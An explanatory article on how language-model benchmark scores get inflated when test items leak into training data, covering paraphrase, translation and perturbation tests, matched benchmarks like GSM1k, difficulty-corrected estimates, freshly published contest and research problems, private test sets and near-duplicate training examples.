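Some researchers have proposed rewriting leaked questions to get an accurate score from a contaminated model. Chai and colleagues also tried this, and it lowered scores on the leaked MMLU items by at most 3.5 points.

Their own method did better. It nudges the numbers that represent the question inside the model, guided by an older version of the same model. On the paraphrased MMLU items, it lowered Llama 3's score from 90.1% to 53.7%, close to the clean model's 56.5%. However, they train the nudges to make the model's answers resemble those of the older version, so the training itself would lower the score somewhat. In its favour, the method lowered scores by only one to four points on a benchmark that hadn't leaked. But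 it also requires access to the model's internals and to an older, less contaminated version, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

Three passes were enough here because they came at the end of training. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget items they saw early, and Wei and colleagues confirmed this by inserting the same test items and other texts at different stages. A model that saw the insertions only in the first quarter of training hadn't memorised them by the end, but one that saw them only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model that saw them spread throughout.

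### Several wordings or languages

If a model sees an item worded in many ways but always with the same answer, its memory of that answer should depend less on any one wording.

Yang and colleagues' programming results fit this idea. HumanEval asks for code in Python. When they trained CodeLlama 13B on the solutions in C, its score rose from 36.0% to only 48.2%. When they trained it on the solutions in C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java together, its score rose to 67.1%, although none of these is Python. But the model also saw five times as many examples, so the larger gain may come partly from extra repetition.

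Memorising a benchmark in one language can also raise a model's score in another. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, translated three English benchmarks into seven languages and trained two models on the translations, one language at a time, for 36 passes. Scores on the English originals rose in 35 of the 42 combinations of model, benchmark and language. On MathQA, a multiple-choice maths benchmark, Llama 3 8B went from 42.0% to between 82% and 95%, depending on the language. On MMLU it went from 63.8% to 80.6% after training in Spanish but only to 66.2% after training in Japanese. Training in European languages generally raised English scores more than training in Asian ones.

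All seven failures were on ARC-Challenge, the school science benchmark. Yao and colleagues suspect poor translation was the cause, because they used Llama 3 8B itself as the translator.

Checks for exact text mostly missed these models. The test that compares question orders flagged only one of the 42. A completion check would have made the contaminated models look cleaner than the clean one, because on MMLU the clean Llama 3 reproduced more of the English answer options (10.0%) than the versions trained on translations (2% to 5%).

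Wei and colleagues tested varied wording more directly. They invented people and gave each a short biography with details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. In one run, they put identical copies of each biography into the pretraining text, up to 256 for some people. In another, they had a language model reword every copy, so the pretraining text never had to repeat a biography word for word.

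Then they asked the models to pick a missing fact about a person from a list of options. When the prompt supplied all the person's other details, the 8-billion-parameter model that had seen identical copies was right every time, compared with 89% for the model that had seen paraphrases. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better for people with many copies.

Identical copies helped most when the prompt resembled the training text, while varied copies helped the model find the fact from a different starting point. Allen-Zhu and Li had already found, in a controlled study of smaller models, that varied wording makes facts easier to retrieve. But when Wei and colleagues asked their smaller model, with about 1 billion parameters, to write out the fact instead of choosing it, the model failed, even though it had trained on the paraphrases.

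### Why one model failed on paraphrased MMLU

In the same training run, Wei and colleagues also included MMLU items, again with a fresh paraphrase for every copy, written according to Yang and colleagues' instructions. Neither the smaller nor the larger model did better than guessing on the original MMLU questions, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues.

The two experiments differed in several ways.

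| | Yang and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| When it saw the items | In fine-tuning, after all other training | Throughout pretraining |
| Repetition | One rewording of each item, 16 times | Up to 256 rewordings of an item |
| MMLU score without the items | 54.8% | 28.0% |
| MMLU score after training on reworded items | 85.9% | About 25% (chance) |

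Model size alone is a poor explanation for the conflict. Yang and colleagues got 82.0% from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is smaller than Wei and colleagues' larger model. The number of copies doesn't explain it either, since the most heavily repeated items in the failed experiment appeared far more than 16 times. But repeating one rewording 16 times may not have the same effect as showing 16 different rewordings once each.

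Timing is a more promising explanation. Fine-tuning leaves a model no time to forget, whereas in Wei and colleagues' run, the model trained on other text between copies of the inserted material. All of that material, including the MMLU items, made up 0.08% of the training text.

But timing can't fully explain the difference, because the same models were trained on the biographies on the same schedule, and those memories did survive. Software rejected any paraphrase of a biography that dropped one of the person's details, so every version contained the same facts word for word, along with a distinctive name that could serve as a cue. A reworded MMLU question may share few distinctive words with the original, so the model has to recognise that the two questions mean the same thing before it can use what it has stored.

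Wei and colleagues' model may have been too weak to do this. After 100 billion tokens of training, the 8-billion-parameter version without any test items scored 28.0% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The smaller Llama 2 began at 45.3%. A model that can't interpret an exam question is unlikely to match it to a paraphrase. The same 8-billion-parameter design reached 53.9% with five times as much training text, so repeating the paraphrase experiment on that version would be a good test of this explanation.

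Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of contaminated examples in pretraining isn't enough for a model to generalise on the task. None of these studies varied training stage, repetition and model size together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

If recalling a memorised answer depends this much on recognising the reworded question, stronger models should do it more often, because they understand paraphrases and translations better and memorise items from fewer copies. Rewording would then be a poor test of memorisation for the models whose scores people care about most. This conclusion is extrapolated from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

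### Changes that leave the answer in place

Rewording a question, translating it or shuffling its options doesn't change the right answer, so a model that recognises the question can still give the answer it memorised.

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, compared several detection methods on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They deliberately trained models on test items from MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark. One method rotates the answer options and counts an item as correct only if the model gets it right in every order.

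After three training passes over the test items, Qwen2-VL scored 99.0% on the original items and 92.7% with the answer options rotated. The clean model, which had not trained on those items, scored 62.0% and 56.0%. Both models lost about six points, so rotating the options did not expose the 37 points that the first model had gained from training on the test.

The researchers got that result when they retrained the whole language part of the model. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, rotating the options cut the contaminated model's score from 96.0% to 55.8%. So whether a memorised answer survives shuffled options can depend on which parameters were trained, and an outside evaluator has no way of knowing that.

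Logic puzzles allow a cleaner comparison between changing the words and changing the problem. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights." The only solution is that Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave.

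Renaming Ann and Bob or swapping the order of their statements doesn't change the solution. But if Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", Ann must be the knave and Bob the knight. The puzzle looks almost the same and is about as hard, but anyone who recites the old solution gets both people wrong.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size and then changed the puzzles. They measured memorisation as the share of puzzles that a model solved before the change but not after. In the notation of the last section, this is *L*/*n*, the number of lost answers divided by the number of items. Unlike the perturbation gap, this measure ignores gained answers, so an inconsistent model will score above zero even if it has memorised nothing. In the earlier example of 50 lost and 20 gained answers out of 500, the measure would be 10% and the gap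 would be 6%.

On training puzzles with eight people, the measure reached about 50%. Changing a statement in a puzzle exposed more memorisation than rewording the puzzle did. The models could evidently recognise a familiar puzzle after it was reworded, so an evaluator who tried only rewording would have underestimated how much they had memorised.

The exception among the language changes was swapping the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The models then got almost everything wrong. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty and ignore the new rule. If so, the drop comes from a general habit and should not all be counted as memory of particular puzzles.

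### Making the memory give a wrong answer

A better test changes the question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong, while keeping it similar enough to trigger the memory.

Park and colleagues built such a test for images. If a photo shows a 35 mph sign and the question asks for the speed limit, they choose a different option as the correct answer, say 45. GPT-4o then describes in detail how the photo would have to look for 45 to be right, and an image generator redraws it, keeping the outlines of the original scene. People check the results and discard any question that no longer has a clear answer. This left only 440 of the 765 items in RealWorldQA, a benchmark of real-world scenes.

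They used these images to look for models trained on paraphrases. GPT-4o reworded the RealWorldQA questions with as little overlap as possible, and they trained LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on the reworded versions. After three training passes with a small set of added parameters, it scored 59.1% on the original benchmark and 38.9% on the changed images. The model without this training scored 52.1% on the original benchmark and 56.4% on the changed images, so the changed images were no harder.

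Most other versions showed the same pattern. The weakest signal on RealWorldQA came from a model trained for a single pass, with more of its parameters updated. Its score fell by 2.7 points, which could be chance with 440 items, although the clean model's score rose by 4.3.

This is good evidence that changing the answer can reveal that a model has memorised reworded items. But the researchers reworded only the questions and used the same photos in training and testing, so each photo could act as an exact cue for the stored answer. Memorisation would be harder to detect in a text-only model whose training data contained no exact part of the test item.

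The method also needs the changed image to resemble the original. In 8 of the 440 RealWorldQA images, the redrawn scene differed noticeably. A contaminated model may get both versions of such an item right, presumably because the new picture doesn't trigger the memorised answer and the model answers from the image instead. An evaluator who makes a large change to be safe may therefore miss the contamination.

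Some benchmarks already contain suitable pairs of questions. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two things a word refers to, as in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big." If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy. Wei and colleagues put only one item from each pair into the training data. Their models then did worse on its twin than on items they had never seen in any form, as one would expect if the twin triggered the memorised answer. The memorised answers also didn't carry over between the fill-in and multiple-choice formats.

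NaturalBench does the same with real photographs, pairing scenes that look alike but have different answers. When Park and colleagues trained LLaVA on one half of the pairs, it scored as high as 98.6% on that half but 53.1% on the other. The clean model scored about 66% on both. Memorising one half therefore lowered the model's score on the other by about 13 points.

Yao and colleagues left the questions unchanged but replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions in the benchmark. This makes an item easier for a model that understands the question, because most of the new options have nothing to do with it. But it can mislead a model that has memorised which answers are correct, because the model may recognise all four options.

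With these options, the clean Llama 3 rose from 63.8% to 90.1% on MMLU. The version trained on Spanish translations fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, so the test detected memorisation even though the model had seen the questions in another language. The test worked less well on MathQA, where most options are numbers. The version trained on the English MathQA items gained 0.3 points, compared with 13.6 for the clean model, but it had started at 97.8% and could gain at most 2.2.

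A model is also easier to confuse after 36 passes than after three. When Park and colleagues tried this test on LLaVA after one to three passes, every contaminated version scored higher, by 1 to 21 points. They counted these as misses because they flagged a model only if its score fell. That seems a little harsh, since the clean model gained 34 points, and an evaluator who could compare against it would have had good reason to be suspicious.

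### When remembering is the ability

Suppose a benchmark asks which hormone lowers blood sugar, and a model answers "insulin" because that question was in its training data. If it still answers correctly when the question is reworded or translated into any language, and can use the fact to answer a question about diabetes, it's hard to argue that it doesn't know the fact. Doctors also learned this by reading it. When a question asks for a fact, remembering may be the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.

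Yao and colleagues count a model as contaminated only if what it learned from the test data doesn't generalise. By that definition, a model that saw a test item and really learned the fact isn't contaminated. This is a reasonable way to describe what a model knows, but it doesn't make the score reliable.

A benchmark of facts is a sample from a much larger field. Suppose a model knows 60% of a field of 100,000 facts, and a benchmark asks about 500 of them. If the benchmark leaks and the model learns enough answers to raise its score from 60% to 95%, it has gained 175 facts. These are real knowledge, but they raise the share of the field it knows only from 60% to about 60.2%. As an estimate of that share, 95% is far too high, even if the model still answers correctly when the questions are changed.

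Memorised answers to reasoning questions are also useless in themselves. A model that replies "$18" to every version of the problem about Janet's ducks can't work out what a farmer would earn from selling 20 eggs. The benchmark includes the problem only to test whether the model can solve problems of that kind, and a model that recalls the answer doesn't have to solve it.

People who are good at maths remember many methods, and a method a model remembers is also part of its ability, as long as the model can tell when it applies. In Huang and colleagues' test with harder problems, models sometimes failed to tell this and used the method for the original problem on a changed version it no longer fitted.

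Training on a set of problems can teach a model how to reason as well as the answers. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 10,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with eight people, showing it only the final answers. Its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from nearly zero to 52%, and it reached about 90% on new puzzles with four or five people.

Memorisation and generalisation rose together. As Llama 3 trained for longer, it memorised a larger share of its training puzzles, but of those it could solve, it failed a smaller share after they were changed. In another experiment, it got better at new puzzles even though every training solution misidentified at least one person, which it can't have done by reciting those solutions. GPT-4o mini didn't improve when every solution was wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

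Evidence that a model has memorised some answers isn't evidence that it can't reason, so memorisation and reasoning need separate tests. The best evidence of reasoning is performance on problems whose answers the model can't have stored.

Many benchmarks mix questions that test knowledge with questions that test reasoning. MMLU, for example, has questions about historical facts and about the outcome of invented legal cases. If a model's score holds up after rewording, the model may know the history but have only memorised the answers to the legal cases. Evaluators would do well to separate the two kinds of question before choosing how to change them. They can change the numbers in a maths problem to get a new answer, but they can't change which hormone lowers blood sugar, so the only real option for factual questions is to ask about other facts.

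The table matches each condition for robust memory with changes that the memory may survive and a test that could still reveal it.

| Condition | Changes the memory may survive | Test that could still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on several wordings or languages | Rewording, translation, a prompt with fewer clues | For multiple choice, replace the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. For facts, ask about related facts that were not in the benchmark. |
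| The model saw the items several times late in training | Rewording, and in some models shuffled options | Compare its scores with those of a version from before the exposure, on both the benchmark and new items. |
| The model can match a reworded question to a stored one | Rewording, new names, reordered statements | Change a number or a premise so that the question looks familiar but has a different answer. |
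| The change leaves the answer intact | Any change that the model can see through | Use a twin question for which the memorised answer is wrong. |

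## Testing with new items and with a second benchmark

If a score doesn't drop when the questions are changed, it may be sound, or the model may have recognised the questions anyway. New questions can help distinguish these cases, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem written after its developer collected the training data.

Evaluators get fresh items like these mainly by writing a second version of the benchmark, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty, or by waiting for others to publish suitable problems, such as those in this year's maths contests. They can also keep the test questions private, so that the questions never reach the web.

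### A twin of GSM8K

The best-known benchmark built to match an older one is GSM1k. The older benchmark, GSM8K, was then the standard test of grade-school maths, and many people suspected that models had trained on it. To find out, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write new problems in the same style, without help from a language model (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

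Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write new ones that took the same number of steps. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a further audit. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the team removed more problems until the two sets matched, which left 1,205.

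The researchers also checked that the new benchmark was no harder than GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems, compared with 4.36 new ones.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Phi and Mistral models scored lower in almost every version and size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's exact text also tended to have larger drops, as you would expect if memorization was part of the cause. But the leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, scored about the same on both sets.

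Even the models whose scores dropped a lot could do some maths. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' steady scores. The developers may have been more careful to remove test items from the training data, or the models may have been so good at grade-school maths that seeing the items made little difference. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and a company is unlikely to clean the data for its largest model alone. This fits the formula from the first section, in which inflation shrinks as true ability approaches 100%.

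Writing a twin by hand is slow, so some researchers now generate new items with language models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a textbook chapter. One model writes a chain of reasoning steps and then a question that requires them, and a second model checks both. If the questions leak, the researchers can generate another set. Experts who solved a random tenth of the questions found wrong answers in 3% of the machine learning set and none in two finance sets. The researchers cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU.

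### How large a drop has to be

New items cost the evaluator some precision. Suppose a model scores 66% on a benchmark's 500 old items and 60% on 500 new ones. The two sets contain different questions, so the evaluator can't compare them item by item and has to allow for luck in the choice of both:

**standard error = √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n*₁ + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)/*n*₂)**

With *s*₁ = 0.66, *s*₂ = 0.60 and 500 items in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 3.0 percentage points. The 95% interval for the six-point difference runs from about 0 to 12, so the old score could be inflated by as much as 12 points or not at all. In the earlier paired test, where the model answered two versions of the same 500 items, the interval for a six-point gap was 2.8 to 9.2.

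To get the same precision from two separate sets, the evaluator would need about 1,700 items in each. Writing more new items alone wouldn't be enough, because with only 500 old ones, the standard error can't fall below 2.1 points.

GSM1k is large enough to detect a drop like Phi-2's. With roughly 1,300 old problems and 1,205 new ones, the standard error of the drop is about two points for a model that solves just over half of them. A six-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but a two-point drop in a single model easily could be.

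This calculation also assumes that the new items are exactly as hard as the old ones, but Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photos were apparently harder.

### Using other models to correct for difficulty

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for difficulty by testing a set of other models, which they call reference models. Their method has four steps:

1. Test the reference models on both the old items and the new ones.
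2. Fit a curve that predicts a model's old score from its new one.
3. Use the curve to find what the suspect model should score on the old items.
4. Subtract this from what it actually scored. The difference is the estimated inflation.

In their illustration, a model scores 72% on the old items and 60% on the new ones. The old items are much harder, and the curve shows that a model with 60% on the new items should get only 37% on the old ones. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points, whereas subtracting the new score from the old one would give only 12.

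The curve comes from the models' rankings. Let *F*₁(*s*) be the share of reference models that score *s* or less on the old items, and *F*₂(*s*) the same for the new items. Then:

**estimated inflation = old score − *F*₁⁻¹(*F*₂(new score))**

A model that ranks in the middle on the new items, for example, should also rank in the middle on the old ones. The researchers smooth the curve, then repeat the calculation with random samples of the reference models and items to see how much the estimate depends on which ones they chose.

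They tested this on 61 models they had fine-tuned, mostly on half of a benchmark's test items. They used the other half to measure each score's actual inflation, and the estimates matched it closely (*r*² = 0.94). The method caught 98% of the contaminated models when it used new items, and 89% of the models trained on the exact questions when it used reworded items. On GSM8K, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large with new items as with reworded ones, so rewording alone missed more than half of it.

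When they applied the method to published models, they estimated that Mistral 7B's GSM8K score of 39 was inflated by 8 points and Llama 3 70B's ARC-Challenge score by about 7.6 points.

The correction depends on the choice of reference models. If they have also trained on the old items, the method measures only how much more the suspect model gained than they did. Dekoninck and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write the new items, and they warn that a model may score higher on questions it wrote. A newly released leading model may also be better than every reference model, which puts it beyond the end of the curve, where there is little data to base a prediction on.

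### Problems published after the model

Maths contests have new problems every year, which organisers try to make original. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on contest problems within hours or days of their release, too soon for a developer to have trained on them.

They also used the contests to check older scores, comparing models with human contestants to allow for one year's problems being harder. A model that matched the top 10% of contestants on AIME 2025, for example, should also have matched the top 10% on AIME 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than this on the 2024 problems, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest whose problems may be less likely to be in developers' training data.

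This is fairly good evidence that AIME 2024 scores were inflated. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, and if the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than people, many models would have done unexpectedly well without having been trained on them.

A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a problem is new. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem online. The researchers think the effect on scores was small because most of these problems were easy.

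Small contests also produce wide error bars, and the published error bars are probably too narrow. GPT-5 scored 91.3% across 130 problems, with a published margin of 2.4 points either way. The calculation behind that margin counts four attempts at each problem as four separate problems. If the model always got the same result on all four attempts at a problem, the margin for estimating its score on similar problems would be nearly five points.

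The contests have since become too easy. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reproduces MathArena's results from September 2026, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on AIME 2026. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that MathArena has retired its contests and now takes questions from new research papers instead.

Its ArXivMath benchmark gets a new edition most months, and each edition stays in use for three months. A language model screens recent papers, writes questions that each have a single answer proved in the source paper, and checks that each question makes sense without that paper. A person then reviews the questions. An edition takes about $100 in model fees and a day of human work. The models under test can run code but can't go online, where they could look up the papers.

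The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models on the 2026 editions.

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |

Of the 57 questions in the August edition, 25 came from papers that settled an open problem. GPT-6.1 Sol missed the equivalent of two questions, so it must have got at least 23 of those 25 right. Some of the August papers may have been public before the model's training ended, so its October score is more reliable evidence.

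Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always do about as well on editions from after their release as on earlier ones, so leaks seem to have had little effect. One possible exception is Kimi, whose score fell by more than 18 points in October, though a drop that size is just within the range of chance because each edition has only about 50 questions.

A language model from OpenAI also helped to write these questions, and another OpenAI model scored highest. The MathArena team responds that, across 28 models, scores on ArXivMath have a 0.95 correlation with scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath, which human experts wrote. This makes a large bias towards OpenAI's models unlikely, but the 28 models differ so much in ability that the correlation wouldn't reveal an advantage of a few points for one family.

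*LiveBench* (2024) covers more subjects, including coding, data analysis and language. Its questions come from recent contests, papers, news articles and datasets, and software marks the answers against a fixed key. Some of its tasks are harder versions of tasks from older benchmarks.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers support claims of record performance, reports that LiveBench's organisers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole set is replaced in roughly six months. At that rate, if a model's training data ended three months before the test, about half of the questions were already public when the training data ended. Anyone who wants a score on fresh items therefore needs to know the age of the questions as well as the date of the test.

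### Keeping the questions private

A private test set can stay useful longer, because nobody can copy its questions onto the web. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't check the results, and that the owners may give only some companies access. Good private questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors.

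Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They thought developers probably wouldn't train on the questions, but kept some finished problems in reserve in case one did.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) proposes a compromise in which benchmark owners, under independent oversight, hide their questions and keep replacing them but publish how they write and check them. The paper bases this proposal on an economic argument about who pays for good questions and doesn't test whether it would work. Developers can also switch to a different benchmark, such as SWE-bench Pro, a replacement for SWE-bench Verified that the next section covers.

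Keeping a benchmark private may do little to prevent saturation, the point at which the best models score so similarly that the benchmark can't distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They found high saturation in 29, and no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks.

But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of the 60 were saturated, so four picked at random would all be unsaturated about one time in 16. Even if none of the private ones had been saturated, this would have been only weak evidence that privacy helps.

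Their measure of saturation is also generous. They compare the gap between the first and fifth model with its standard error, but replace the number of items with its square root, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results:

**saturation = exp(−(gap/standard error)²)**

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated when their formula gives 0.7 or more. For a benchmark of 500 items, the formula uses about 22 in place of the item count. If the best models score around 90%, such a benchmark can count as highly saturated even when the first and fifth models are five points apart, a clear difference by the usual standard error. When Akhtar and colleagues used the real number of items instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, though the order of the benchmarks changed little.

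A test can be saturated without being contaminated. If several models really can solve 95% of a private test, it is saturated even though every score is sound. Keeping the questions private can prevent models from memorising them, but the test can still become saturated as models get better at maths. FrontierMath's questions are mostly private, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on the benchmark's hardest part, while the company's later Claude Fable 5 scored 88%.

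### New questions of a familiar kind

A model can't have memorized the answers to new questions, but it may still have had a lot of practice with that type of question. Benchmark questions often follow a narrow pattern, and a model that learns the pattern will do well on new questions that share it.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of benchmark test items. They used embeddings to find the training examples closest to each test item, and a language model to judge which were duplicates. They counted an example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, even if it posed a more general problem.

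They searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and 1% of the earlier text. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in that data, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The true CodeForces figure is probably higher, since they searched so little of the early text and their judge missed some duplicates that people had identified.

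The MBPP result is less surprising given how common the exercises are. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers write this function all the time, so any large collection of code will contain many versions of it. It would be odd to call them all leaks, but because of them an MBPP score can't show how a model handles problems that weren't in its training data.

Developers' usual filters remove few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tried the filtering methods published for Olmo 3, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with some standard alternatives. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, they removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

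To measure how duplicates affect scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on the other half. They also tested it on a second, control benchmark meant to measure the same ability. If the training improved that ability, the control score should rise too. They call the gain shallow generalisation if only the first benchmark's score rises, including on items the model hasn't seen.

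They used three benchmarks: MuSR, which requires deductions from long stories such as murder mysteries; ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles about working out who owns what from a list of clues; and MBPP. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a range where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate.

| Benchmark and control | Before training | Unseen items, after exact copies | Unseen items, after semantic duplicates | Control, before training | Control, after semantic duplicates |
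|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, TrueDetective | 66.0 | 87.3 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge | 36.9 | 43.4 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 50.1 | 49.3 to 50.7 |
| MBPP, HumanEval | 46.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

The MuSR result shows that new items from the same benchmark can still overstate what a model can do. After training on exact copies of half the items, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the half it hadn't seen. An evaluator who used the unseen half as a fresh test would have found almost no gap and concluded that the score was sound. The score did predict how the model would do on more MuSR questions, but training on 125 items had raised it by over 20 points without improving results on the control, a different set of detective stories.

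Training on text about similar topics didn't have this effect. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training examples closest to MuSR that weren't duplicates, its score stayed between 65% and 69%. However, the duplicates came with worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so Olmo 3 may have learned a good method for this kind of story from that reasoning.

The other two benchmarks gave different results. Semantic duplicates didn't help on unseen ZebraLogic puzzles, and one version lowered the score by more than 8 points. This comparison was already compromised, because the researchers found exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic test in Olmo 3's training data, a problem the Olmo team has since fixed. On MBPP, semantic duplicates seem to have brought a real improvement in programming, since they raised the score by 7 points on unseen items and by nearly 12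 on HumanEval, the control benchmark.

### A more realistic dose

A model that has just trained only on duplicates of a benchmark is an extreme case, so the researchers estimated how common duplicates are in ordinary training data. For a given MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples were semantic duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 of all training examples.

They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes through this data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than versions trained on clean data.

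This is closer to normal training, but calling it "realistic" overstates this a little. The rate comes from MBPP, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Because they duplicated 125 items at once, MuSR-style stories made up 5% of the training examples, and the model was trained on each one ten times. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap came from the clean model getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The Qwen results are more convincing because a clear gap had already appeared by the fifth pass.

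### Choosing a control benchmark

The case for shallow generalisation depends on the controls, and Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, and a test this hard for the model would barely show a modest improvement. Each score also had a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a change of less than nine points would be hard to tell from chance. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, so there was little reason to expect practice with logic puzzles to help.

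HumanEval was the best match of the three controls, because it tests the same skill as MBPP and Olmo 3 scored well above zero on it to begin with. It was also the only control on which scores clearly improved in these tests. So the MuSR experiments show that practice can carry over to new items of the same kind, but they are much weaker evidence that the benefit is limited to such items. In the experiment with the more realistic dose, one of the Qwen models improved modestly on TrueDetective.

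A useful control benchmark tests the same ability with questions from a different source. The model should score well above chance on it but well below 100%, so that its score can rise or fall. A similar answer format also helps. Dekoninck and colleagues used MathQA as a control for GSM8K and estimated that Phi-2's GSM8K score was 39 points too high. But GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while their MathQA test required it to choose an option immediately. They suspect that this difference accounts for much of the 39 points, because Phi-2's developers had trained it to reason in steps.

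Developers can test a model on both benchmarks before and after a round of training. Outsiders usually have only the finished model, so they need other models for comparison. If most models that score 70% on one maths benchmark score about 60% on another, a model that scores 70% and 35% is worth investigating. Using several comparison models makes it less likely that an oddity in one of them explains the result.

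Spiesberger and colleagues also discuss an objection to their whole approach, which is that developers may not need a model that can handle unfamiliar kinds of problem if they can train it on every common kind. Perhaps language models are useful in practice because their training covers so much. The researchers accept that broad coverage is a reasonable goal but think developers should be open about pursuing it, because people usually read a benchmark score as evidence of how a model will cope with something new. They also doubt that even very thorough coverage would be as good as the ability to generalise.

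Which matters more depends on what the model is for. A company that needs thousands of short Python functions benefits from a model that has practised writing them, and MBPP is a fair test of that. A research lab with an unusual problem needs evidence from problems less like standard exercises.

### High scores on unpublished research problems

Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 calculations from experts' current research, in areas from fluid flow to black holes, whose answers had not been published. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while a specialist in a neighbouring field would need much longer.

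Every answer was a number or a list of numbers that would be very hard to guess. Many of the problems were altered versions of published calculations, like the stronger perturbations in earlier sections. One took a calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime and asked for the result in four dimensions. A model had to adapt the equations and then write a program to solve them numerically. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 used formulas from the original paper that hold only in five dimensions, and got it wrong.

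GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web and run code, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Without web search it got 46. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 either way. No model solved the one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed with web access. It asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the researchers say the solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

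GPT-6 Astra was right in several other cases where it had at first seemed to make a mistake. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. An evaluator who trusted the original answer key would have underestimated the model.

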